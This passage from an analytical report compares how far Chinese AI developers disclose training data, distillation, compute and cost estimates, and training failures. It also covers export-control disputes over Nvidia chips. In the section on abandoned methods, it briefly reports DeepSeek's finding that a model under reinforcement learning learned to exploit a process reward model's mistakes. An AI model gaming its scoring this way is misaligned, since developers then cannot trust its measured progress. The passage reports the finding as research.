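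SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The gain from rewriting once, 3.6 points, is nearly four times the standard error of the difference. The further gain from ten versions, 1.6 points, is only about 1.6 times its standard error and could be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports rewriting, but gives weaker evidence for rewriting many times. For the actual training, Moonshot rewrote each collection at most twice, rather than ten times. It also warns that synthetic text can introduce factual errors and toxic content, and that the method may not work as well for other subjects.

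The K2.5 report also gives more detail about an experiment than about the final model. Moonshot compared three ways of adding images to the training, using the same total amounts of text and image tokens each time. Adding images from the start at 10% of the mixture did slightly better than adding them late at 50%, for example scoring 65.7 against 61.5 on reading text in images. For K2.5 itself, Moonshot writes that it chose a "moderate" share from early in training, but its description of the pre-training gives no number.

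### What an outsider still could not rebuild

Someone with enough money could copy Meituan's sequence of steps or Moonshot's rewriting method, but the result would be a different dataset. The LongCat-Flash report does not provide Meituan's original web pages, the quality classifier and its cutoffs, the scores that set the mixture, or the length of the 70% phase. The K2 report does not provide Moonshot's prompts, the standard for accepting a rewritten passage, the amount of rewritten text, or the shares of K2's four categories. Neither company names the model that wrote its synthetic pre-training data.

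The next table compares the four data sections on the remaining items. "Not mentioned" means only that an item is absent from the sections on pre-training data, including any mid-training.

| Item | LongCat-Flash | MiMo-V2.6 | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Steps and some tools, but no cutoffs | Not described | Mostly by reference to Kimi K1.5 | Removal of bulk-generated pages; otherwise largely by reference to V3 |
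| Synthetic data | Yes, method described | Agent examples of unstated origin | Yes, method described | Agentic data of unstated origin |
| Model that wrote it | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Licensed data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Customers' data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Contamination checks | Method and thresholds | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

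All four companies are rated "partial" for what they disclose about training data. Judging by these four, a company's size is a poor guide to how much it discloses. Meituan discloses the most. Xiaomi gives the most precise token counts but doesn't describe its filtering. Moonshot falls between the two, describing one technique in detail and saying little about the rest.

Reports from both groups leave gaps on licences and customers' data. Xiaomi and Meituan used books, but neither states whether it bought or licensed them. Meituan's pre-training section does not mention its many customers' reviews and messages, which could be useful training text. Meituan does disclose one internal source, its business risk reports, which supplied some of the questions used in post-training to teach LongCat-Flash when to refuse a request.

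Alongside the MiMo-V2.6 report, Xiaomi published a set of reinforcement-learning tasks, the programs that check the answers, and the training software. Researchers can use these to run part of the training that follows pre-training themselves, but the release does not reveal what was in the pre-training data.

### Distillation and the authors of synthetic data

A complete account of training data would include every model whose outputs were used in it. Developers are fairly open about this when they distil from their own models. DeepSeek describes the specialist models it combined into V4. Moonshot trained nine teacher models for Kimi K3, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into one model, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary published on Substack. Xiaomi distilled MiMo-V2.6 into a small model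 from Alibaba's Qwen family and named both models in the result's title, MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B.

The reports do not always name the models used to produce training data. Moonshot says only that "a large language model" did the rewriting for K2. Meituan had "several different LLMs" answer each mathematics problem in post-training and kept the most consistent answer. These may have been the companies' own models or models whose licences allow such use, so the omissions are not evidence that either company copied a competitor.

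The gap matters because two American developers have accused all three startups of distilling from their models. In January 2025, shortly after the release of R1, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had done this, but did not publish the evidence. It repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, adding that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

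Later that month Anthropic made a broader accusation in a post titled *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had violated its terms of use by holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms.

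Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used the same post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Their figures are fairly specific but remain allegations, because neither company released the underlying logs. Outsiders therefore cannot check who ran the accounts or whether the answers were used to train a particular model.

The first press reports on Anthropic's post included no reply from the three companies. DeepSeek had addressed OpenAI's earlier accusation in material accompanying its *Nature* paper in September 2025. It denied deliberately including synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of V3's pre-training, but acknowledged that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek later filtered out bulk-generated pages for V4, which may have reduced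 the amount of such text, but it gives no estimate of how much remained.

MiniMax wrote in its June 2025 report on M1 that it had strictly avoided synthetic data when collecting questions and answers for the additional pre-training. The statement does not contradict Anthropic's allegation, because it concerns an earlier model and does not cover post-training.

Testing these allegations would require a list of the models used to generate the post-training data, with the amount from each. Token counts would not be enough. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, a generous assumption, the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would total 1.5 billion tokens, or about 0.005% of V4-Pro's pre-training. But the same number of exchanges could matter a great deal in post-training. Meituan, for example, reports only thousands of successful examples of its agents repairing software.

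Anthropic's post names none of the six large companies, but one of them, ByteDance, had faced a similar accusation earlier. In December 2023 The Verge reported that ByteDance had used OpenAI's models in developing its own language model, against OpenAI's terms. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account while it investigated. ByteDance replied that it had used text generated by GPT models to annotate data early in the project and had removed that text from its training data around mid-2023. It also said that Microsoft had licensed it to use GPT models in products outside China. Unlike ByteDance, Moonshot and MiniMax had not confirmed any part of the accusations against them when these first appeared.

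## What do they say about compute and cost?

In December 2024 DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, based on the GPU-hours used and an assumed rental price. It also named the chips and said how many it used. DeepSeek has not disclosed the GPU-hours or the chips used for V4, its newer and larger model.

The table compares what six of the companies disclose. It leaves out Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi, whose hardware figures are unconfirmed as of December 2026. A dash marks any other unconfirmed item.

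| Model | Chips | Time | Stated training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | 2.788 million GPU-hours | $5.576 million |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning training only | 512 H800 | 147,000 GPU-hours | $294,000 |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning only | 512 H800 | Three weeks | About $530,000 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | H800, number unconfirmed | – | – |
| ERNIE 4.5 (Baidu) | 2,016 H800 | – | – |
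| Ling-Plus (Ant) | Five unnamed types | – | 5.08 to 6.35 million yuan per trillion tokens |
| LongCat-Flash (Meituan) | Tens of thousands, type not named | 30 days | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

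### Checking DeepSeek's figures

Outsiders can estimate the computing in a pre-training run with a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of arithmetic operations that training takes per active parameter per token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

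V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training, or 9.59 billion GPU-seconds. Each chip therefore averaged about 343 trillion FLOP per second.

That is a believable speed. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives the H100's peak as about 990 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format, and the H800 has the same peak. V3's training thus reached about 35% of the peak, a share engineers call utilisation. Utilisation is always below 100% because chips sometimes wait for data and for each other. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit format in which the chip's peak is twice as high. Utilisation was about 17% when measured against the FP8 peak.

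The check can detect only a gross understatement. H800s running nonstop at full 8-bit speed would have needed about 460,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek's figure is nearly six times that, so it is physically possible, but the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

Some people doubted the figure because it was so small. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions these doubts and compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100-hours. Most of the difference comes from the design of the two models. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the same rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 11.5 times V3's total, and Meta used 11.6 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek did for pre-training, so the chips in the two runs worked at almost the same average speed.

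*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result with its own cost model, predicting 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. This prediction is weaker evidence than the comparison with Llama because it uses a rule of thumb for the number of tokens (20 per parameter) rather than DeepSeek's figure. The predicted cost, $2.9 million, is about half of DeepSeek's because the model assumes cheaper computing.

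### What the rule misses

The rule counts only the arithmetic that involves the model's weights, not attention's comparisons between tokens, which make up more of the work as texts get longer. For V4, DeepSeek raised the length of the training texts in steps from about 4,000 tokens to a million, though V4's compressed attention limits the extra work. The rule also leaves out arithmetic that a developer repeats to save memory, as DeepSeek did with many intermediate results in V4.

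These omissions can be large. Tencent's 2024 report on Hunyuan-Large uses a factor of about 9.59 instead of 6, which makes its compute estimate 60% higher. The figures below all use 6, so they are better for comparing models than for stating any one model's exact compute.

| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large (Tencent) | 52 billion | 7 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
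| ERNIE 4.5 (Baidu) | 47 billion | – | – |
| Seed-OSS (ByteDance) | 36 billion | 12 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Ling-1T (Ant) | About 50 billion | More than 20 trillion | More than 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | 15 billion | 27 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| LongCat-Flash (Meituan) | 27 billion on average | About 20 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
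| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 104 billion | Not published | – |
| MiniMax-M1, added training only | 46 billion | 7.5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour. At that price, pre-training would have cost $5.328 million, training on longer texts $238,000 and post-training $10,000. At $3 an hour, the total would be about $8.4 million. DeepSeek trained on its own cluster, so these figures estimate what renting the GPUs would have cost.

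The figure covers only what DeepSeek calls the "official training" of V3. The report states that it excludes earlier research and smaller experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It probably also excludes training the R1-series model from which DeepSeek distilled some of V3's reasoning ability, since 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training seem too few to include that.

Critics have often compared the $5.6 million with estimates of all DeepSeek's hardware. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20, and had spent more than $1 billion on servers. Both figures could be right, because the $5.6 million is the rental value of 2,048 chips for about two months, while the server figure is the price of the company's whole stock of hardware, which it also uses for research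 and for serving customers. People who read the $5.6 million as the cost of developing V3 from scratch were mistaken.

In November 2025, CNBC reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking model had cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot replied in a public question-and-answer session that the number was not official, and that the cost was hard to quantify because a major part of it was research and experiments. At DeepSeek-V3's training speed and GPU price, pre-training K2 would cost about $4.8 million, so the reported figure is roughly the cost of one final run.

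None of the nine companies is known to have published the compute used for a model's experiments alongside that used for its final run. Epoch AI, a research group, has tried to separate the two for MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Z.ai. It compares each company's total spending on research computing, which both had disclosed in connection with their stock-market listings, with the estimated dollar cost of the FLOPs used for its released models. Because companies pay for computing months before a release, Epoch matches each period of spending with models released one quarter later. The same procedure suggested that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than to the final runs of released models.

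Energy use is even harder to find. DeepSeek got no point for it in Stanford's transparency index. An H800 draws at most 700 watts, so the chips could have used at most about 2 gigawatt-hours over 2.788 million GPU-hours. Cooling, networking and the rest of the servers would add to that, but the amount can't be calculated from DeepSeek's figures.

### The price of a reasoning model

Two of the startups have published the separate cost of reinforcement learning, for one model each. DeepSeek published its figures with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. Training R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, took about 198 hours on 512 H800s. Training R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same chips, and creating data for it took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour.

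The $294,000 is in addition to V3's cost, since R1 starts from V3's base model. Together they come to about $5.9 million. That total excludes preparatory experiments on smaller models. DeepSeek acknowledged in the paper's supplement that it also owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them for those experiments.

MiniMax's figure for M1 is similar. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800s at a cost of $0.53 million. It also gives a total of about 258,048 GPU-hours, which was probably calculated from the chip count and the duration, since it exactly equals 512 chips × 21 days × 24 hours. The implied price is about $2.05 per GPU-hour.

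Before this stage, MiniMax had pre-trained the model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, which took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule above. At the average speed of DeepSeek's chips, that would have taken about 1.7 million GPU-hours and cost $3.4 million, more than six times the sum that MiniMax advertised. Because the advertised sum leaves out both this training and the cost of the earlier model that M1 builds on, M1's compute disclosure is only "partial".

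### Ant publishes prices without naming the chips

Ant compared the cost of training on different chips in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), its report on the models Ling-Lite and Ling-Plus. It used five types of chip, which it labelled A to E from easiest to hardest to obtain. The table gives Ant's figures for each, and the last column divides peak speed by price.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Memory (GB) | Price per hour (yuan) | Peak speed per yuan |
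|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | 7 | 53 |
| B | 120 | 96 | 4.5 | 27 |
| C | 312 | 80 | 10 | 31 |
| D | 989 | 80 | 27.5 | 36 |
| E | 147 | 96 | 5.64 | 26 |

Some of the unnamed chips are identifiable from their specifications. C matches Nvidia's A100, D matches the H100 and H800, and E is very close to the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China after the US barred the H800. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that Ant had also used Chinese chips, including some from Alibaba and Huawei.

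According to Ant, a trillion tokens of pre-training for Ling-Plus costs about 6.35 million yuan on chip D and 5.08 million, or 20% less, on a "lower-specification hardware system". Ant does not specify which chips make up the cheaper system. Only chip A offers more peak speed per yuan than D, so with B, C or E, Ant could save money only by using a larger share of the chip's peak speed than it does on D.

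Ant also seems to have used chip D rather poorly. Ling-Plus has 28.8 billion active parameters, so training on a trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. At 27.5 yuan an hour, 6.35 million yuan buys about 231,000 hours, so the average speed was about 208 trillion FLOP per second, or 21% of the peak. If Ant had reached DeepSeek's 343 trillion, training on chip D would have cost about 3.9 million yuan, well below the cost on the cheaper system. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic and a different network. Still, the 20% saving applies to Ant's own software and clusters, not to cheap and expensive chips in general.

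Ant trained Ling-Plus on 9 trillion tokens using all five types of chip. At the two prices Ant gives, that would cost between 46 and 57 million yuan, roughly $6 million to $8 million. Ant discloses more about prices than any other company here, but not the number of chips or the hours each type ran, so its grade is "partial".

### Baidu gives the speed and Meituan the time

Baidu reports 47% utilisation for the pre-training of its largest ERNIE 4.5 language model, well above the 35% calculated for V3. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2,016 H800s for the model, but no training hours or token count. If Baidu measured utilisation against the 16-bit peak, those chips could process a trillion tokens in about three and a half days. Without the token count, outsiders can't tell how long pre-training lasted, and the 47% may not apply to the smaller models.

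Meituan discloses enough to estimate the compute used to train LongCat-Flash, but it describes the hardware only as a cluster of tens of thousands of "accelerators", a general word for AI chips. It says it trained the model on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* says the model uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion active parameters depending on the text, with an average of about 27 billion. Based on that average, the training took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost as much as DeepSeek-V3's.

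Doing that in 30 days requires 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. If the cluster had at least 10,000 chips and all of them were used for this run, each averaged at most 125 trillion FLOP per second, about a third of the speed of DeepSeek's H800s. At DeepSeek's speed, 3,650 chips would have been enough. What Meituan has published is consistent with slower chips, less full use of fast ones, or a run on only part of the cluster.

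Türkoğlu's coders counted compute as disclosed for LongCat-Flash. This report rates compute disclosure for both LongCat-Flash and ERNIE 4.5 as only "partial" because neither company gives the GPU-hours of the final run.

### What the newest reports leave out

*DeepSeek-V4* gives many performance figures. A new method of overlapping communication with computation makes ordinary use of the model 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternative methods do. A change to the connections between layers makes one part of the training process take 6.7% longer. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per generated token as V3.2.

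These are all ratios, so none gives the size of the training run. DeepSeek says it tested the communication method on Nvidia and Huawei chips, but doesn't say whether it trained V4 on either. It also warns chip designers that power limits can slow heavily loaded chips, without saying how much electricity the training used.

The token count still allows an estimate of about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Pro, roughly three times V3's. On H800s at V3's average speed, this would take 7.9 million GPU-hours, or more than five months on a cluster of 2,048 chips, and cost about $16 million. But DeepSeek reports no GPU-hours for V4 to check this against, and newer chips could have needed far fewer. The estimate also leaves out V4-Flash, at another 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the more than ten teacher models that DeepSeek distilled into the final model. Post-training took 0.2% of V3's GPU-hours and probably a larger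 share of V4's, but DeepSeek gives no figure for V4.

Moonshot has also become less open about its hardware. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) says that, according to the K2 report, the model was trained on a cluster of H800s. Combined with the parameter and token counts in *Kimi K2*, this is enough to roughly estimate the training compute. Moonshot's launch post for K3 names several chips, but only when describing tests. K3 wrote software for Nvidia's Hopper chips and for those of an unnamed "alternative vendor", and Moonshot ran some benchmarks on H20s instead of the H100s in the official set-up. The later technical report does not give the chips, GPU-hours or token total for the main run.

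Without a token count for K3, the rule gives only its compute per trillion tokens, about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or some 500,000 H800-hours at V3's speed. Moonshot's claim that K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability therefore can't be checked against the compute it used. Neither V4's nor K3's compute is disclosed, but V4's token count makes its compute easier to estimate.

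The newest material from large companies has similar gaps. Tencent gives the number of active parameters in Hy4 but not the number of tokens it was trained on. Meituan reports in the *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) that training on text, images and sound together ran at more than 90% of the speed of training on text alone. Like DeepSeek's percentages, this figure indicates how good the engineering was but not how much computing the training used.

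### Export controls make naming a chip risky

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800 to stay within the limits, and sold it in China until the US tightened the rules a year later. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Baidu could therefore name the chip without implying that they had broken US export rules.

A company that named newer chips could get into trouble with both the US and Chinese governments. The US bars sales to Chinese companies of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper. China's own policies also block imports of Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Renting chips in other countries was long a legal way round the American rules. TechSpot reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were moving training to data centres abroad,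 whose non-Chinese owners could buy Nvidia's chips and sell access to them. A developer that described such an arrangement in a technical report would draw attention to its supplier.

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on X that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used more of these Blackwell chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with Kratsios, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026).

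OODA Loop later relayed accounts from three unnamed people that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwell. This supports part of the accusation, but not necessarily the claim that Moonshot broke the law, since the rules may have allowed it to use the chips in Thailand. In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a Bloomberg report on a deal for 32 servers with another barred Blackwell chip. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, too few on their own to account for training a model of K3's size.

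Moonshot may not have needed Blackwell chips for the main run. The Next Web reported that Moonshot also had access to 20,000 Hopper chips through Alibaba, though their location is unclear. If K3 used 30 trillion tokens, a little less than V4-Pro, 20,000 chips running at the speed of DeepSeek's H800s would finish the pre-training in about a month. They would take much longer if many of them were H20s, which are also Hopper chips but have less than a sixth of the H800's peak speed. A list of chips and GPU-hours from Moonshot would resolve most of this uncertainty.

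gentic.news' *DeepSeek's Blackwell Gambit* (2026), an AI-written summary of press reports from February 2026, similarly claims that DeepSeek trained its next model on Blackwell chips, possibly in Inner Mongolia. The summary is weak evidence, and DeepSeek's silence about V4's hardware neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

Export controls are a plausible reason for this silence, but they can't be the only one. They don't explain why Moonshot withheld K3's token count, unless it wanted to prevent estimates of its total compute. American developers, who can buy the chips freely, are often silent too, as their scores in Stanford's index showed. Ant's report fits the export explanation better, because it gives the speed, memory and price of each chip and withholds only its name.

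Chinese companies have been quite open about their shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum in 2026 that "we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026). Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it lacked computing power, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

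The rules have since become stricter. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre after the US announced limits on remote access by Chinese companies, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Renting chips abroad had been the safest arrangement for developers to disclose, but the new limits give them a reason to keep quiet about that too.

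## What failures do they admit?

Developers admit four kinds of failure: problems during training, methods they tried and dropped, weaknesses of the finished model, and mistakes they corrected after release. DeepSeek, for example, describes how V4's training became unstable and how it responded, though it doesn't disclose the model's GPU-hours.

These admissions help different people. An account of a training problem can save another developer a failed run costing millions of dollars. Knowing that a method didn't work, and under what conditions, helps researchers decide whether to try it. Stated weaknesses mainly help people who build products on the model, and corrections matter to anyone who has already tested it.

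### Training that went wrong

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that loss spikes kept recurring during training and that going back to a saved copy of the model helped only temporarily. DeepSeek traced the spikes to abnormally large values in the mixture-of-experts layers. Routing tokens to experts seemed to make the problem worse.

DeepSeek found two remedies, the first of which it calls Anticipatory Routing. Normally, the network's current weights both process a token and pick its experts. With Anticipatory Routing, the current weights θ*ₜ* still process the text at training step *t*, but the weights from Δ*t* steps earlier pick the experts. To avoid loading both versions of the model at once, DeepSeek fetched the text for step *t* early, computed the routing then and stored the result.

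The older routing made training about 20% slower, so DeepSeek set the system to turn it on automatically only when it detected a spike. The system then returned to a slightly earlier point in training, used the older routing for a while and switched back to normal routing. Returning to an earlier point worked only in combination with the change to the routing.

The second remedy limits the size of the values directly. Each expert contains a unit called SwiGLU, which multiplies two signals, so two large values can produce a much larger one. DeepSeek kept one signal between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10, so their product can't be much larger than 100.

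DeepSeek writes that both remedies work without making the model worse, but that their principles "remain insufficiently understood". It doesn't say how many spikes occurred, how large they were, what value of Δ*t* it used, or how long the older routing stayed on. Other developers can try the remedies, but they can't compare their own spikes with DeepSeek's. V4's grade for failures is therefore "partial".

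DeepSeek can explain a third fix better. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a signal that runs through the whole network. A design called hyper-connections replaces that signal with several parallel ones, four in V4, and mixes them between layers. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable with many such layers. If the mixing enlarged the signals by 10% at each of V4-Pro's 61 layers, they would end up about 335 times as large. DeepSeek therefore restricts the mixing to matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. These matrices can't enlarge the overall signal, no matter how many are applied in succession.

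*Kimi K2* reports a problem with Muon, a method of adjusting a model's weights that Moonshot wanted to use. Models trained with Muon learn more from each token than models trained with the standard method, AdamW. But in a test with a smaller model (53 billion parameters, 9 billion active), the attention logits quickly rose above 1,000. These scores determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. Moonshot writes that values this high usually lead to loss spikes and sometimes make training fail altogether.

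Two existing remedies for overly large attention logits did not suit K2. One caps the logits after the model has calculated them, but the queries and keys used to calculate them can keep growing. The other rescales the queries and keys first, which doesn't work with K2's type of attention because the model never fully computes the keys when it is in use.

Moonshot's own remedy, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the logits. A logit comes from multiplying a "query" by a "key", and attention has many heads, parts that each do this separately. After every training step, Moonshot takes the largest logit *S* in each head. If it is above a limit τ, Moonshot calculates

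γ = τ / *S*

and, in the simplest case, multiplies both the query weights and the key weights by √γ. With K2's limit of 100, a largest logit of 400 gives γ = 0.25. Both sets of weights are halved, and the logit falls to 100. Moonshot adjusts each head separately because only a few of them have the problem.

During K2's training, the largest logits hit the limit early and settled at lower values after about 30% of the steps. Moonshot also published the unsmoothed loss at every step except the very beginning, and the curve shows no spikes. K2's grade for failures is "enough to check" because Moonshot gives the size of the model in which the problem arose, the size of the problem and the formula for the fix, so another laboratory could reproduce both the failure and the remedy.

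*Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory* (Diogenes / Oratis, 2026), a set of third-party notes on Moonshot's technical report, describes two further problems with K3. The first concerned the part of the model that processes images. Moonshot compared training this part from scratch with starting from an existing image model, SigLIP. The SigLIP version had frequent spikes in its gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. The version trained from scratch was more stable and did equally well on image tests, so Moonshot used it.

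The second problem came from Kimi Linear, the earlier model whose attention design K3 builds on. This design keeps a running memory that fades with each token, and part of the calculation divides by the accumulated fading. When the memory had faded almost completely, the result could be too large for a 16-bit number, so Moonshot had to use a slower calculation for some of the work. For K3, Moonshot limited how fast the memory can fade. This keeps the result over a block of 16 tokens below e⁸⁰ (about 5.5 × 10³⁴), which is under the format's maximum of about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

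MiniMax ran into a mismatch between two programs while training M1 with reinforcement learning. One program generated the model's answers and another updated its weights. The two programs should have computed the same probability for any given token, but they didn't, and the rewards stopped rising. MiniMax traced the mismatch to the model's final layer and fixed it by using 32-bit numbers there.

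Large companies describe training problems too. In its 2025 report on Seed1.5-Thinking, ByteDance wrote that reinforcement learning often crashed and that the scores of two runs could differ by as much as 10 points. If researchers compare two training methods using one run of each, a gain of a few points could therefore be chance.

Ant drew its lessons from training Ling-Plus on several types of chip. Small changes to the hardware or model structure could cause problems, including loss spikes. Chips also carried out basic operations slightly differently, and the differences could add up over a long run, so Ant had to align the operations before moving training between platforms. Few American developers would have needed to learn this, but it is useful to other Chinese companies that can't get enough chips of one kind.

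Meituan says more about how it prevented problems with LongCat-Flash than about what went wrong. It penalized very large internal values, balanced the training signals that reach the routing component, and made its computations exactly repeatable, which helps detect chips that silently produce wrong results. It says training had no "irrecoverable loss spikes", the same limited claim that DeepSeek made for V3.

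### Methods the developers gave up

DeepSeek's paper on R1 has a section on unsuccessful attempts, which describes two methods that many researchers considered promising in January 2025. The first was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek gave three reasons for dropping it:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
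- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
- The model being trained learns to exploit the scoring model's mistakes, and retraining the scoring model takes more computing and makes the process more complicated.

The other method was Monte Carlo tree search, which the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero had used to explore possible moves. DeepSeek broke answers into parts and had the model search through different continuations. Text allows far more continuations than a board game allows moves, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, but this tended to leave the model stuck with mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a second model to judge unfinished answers, and that model was hard to train.

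DeepSeek gave no scores for either method and did not say how large the experiments were. It said its results did not show that the methods can't work. Other researchers can use the reasons it gave for the failures as a list of obstacles, but they can't tell how close DeepSeek came to overcoming them.

MiniMax gave up linear attention after using it in products. Most layers of MiniMax-01 and M1 used this method, which condenses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size and needs less computation than full attention, where each token is compared with every earlier one. M2, released in October 2025, went back to full attention in every layer. MiniMax's head of pre-training explained the decision in a blog post.

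In MiniMax's small experiments, models that mixed linear and full attention scored as well on the usual benchmarks as models with only full attention. At a larger scale, the mixed models were clearly worse at complex reasoning that combines several pieces of information. MiniMax developed tests for this weakness and improved the mixed design until it seemed to catch up, but it didn't know whether the result would hold for still larger models or whether there were other weaknesses it hadn't tested for. Linear attention, which needs less computation, also worked poorly with some methods for speeding up a model in use, such as storing the results for text that many requests share.

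MiniMax also tried to convert M2 to a design in which many layers attend only to nearby tokens. The model then got noticeably worse on long texts.

Developers usually choose a design by testing ideas on small models and scaling up the ones that work. MiniMax's account shows how this method can fail, because the company followed it and the benchmarks did not reveal the problem.

MiniMax kept working on attention that needs less compute. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a design that selects the most relevant blocks of earlier text instead of condensing all of it. Over 3 trillion training tokens, a model with this design had almost the same loss as a matched model with full attention, and its training was just as stable. This is encouraging, but given MiniMax's experience with the earlier design, similar loss curves don't rule out a hidden weakness in reasoning.

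Xiaomi reported several failed ideas in its paper on MiMo-7B. The model sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer, so Xiaomi tried penalizing this during reinforcement learning. But unwanted English in a Chinese answer is hard to identify, because mathematics and code contain English anyway. The penalty did not fully solve the problem, and it risked training the model to answer everything in English, which would avoid the penalty.

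Xiaomi also tried teaching MiMo-7B the required answer format with a small set of examples before reinforcement learning. This version started ahead of one trained without the examples but later fell behind it. So a large company was about as open about its failures as DeepSeek had been with R1, although MiMo-7B is a much smaller model.

A developer can also reveal what it has dropped by describing the next model. DeepSeek wrote in its V4 report that it had kept many tested components to reduce risk, which made the design "relatively complex", and that it would try to simplify later models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its report on a model from September 2026, shows some of the results:

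| Part of the design | V4 | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed attention | Two types, in alternating layers | One type |
| Groups of tokens compressed together | Overlap | No overlap |
| Start of training | Full attention first, for 1 trillion tokens in V4-Flash and longer in V4-Pro | Sparse attention from the start |
| Predicting several tokens ahead | Trained with the main model | Separate module, trained afterwards |

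DeepSeek also left out part of Engram, a memory component from its earlier research, because the gain did not justify the extra complexity. It doesn't give the size of that gain. Researchers building on V4 can still learn from these changes which parts may be unnecessary. But V4.1-Flash also has new components and more training data, so its good results don't show that each removal was harmless.

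### Weaknesses of the finished models

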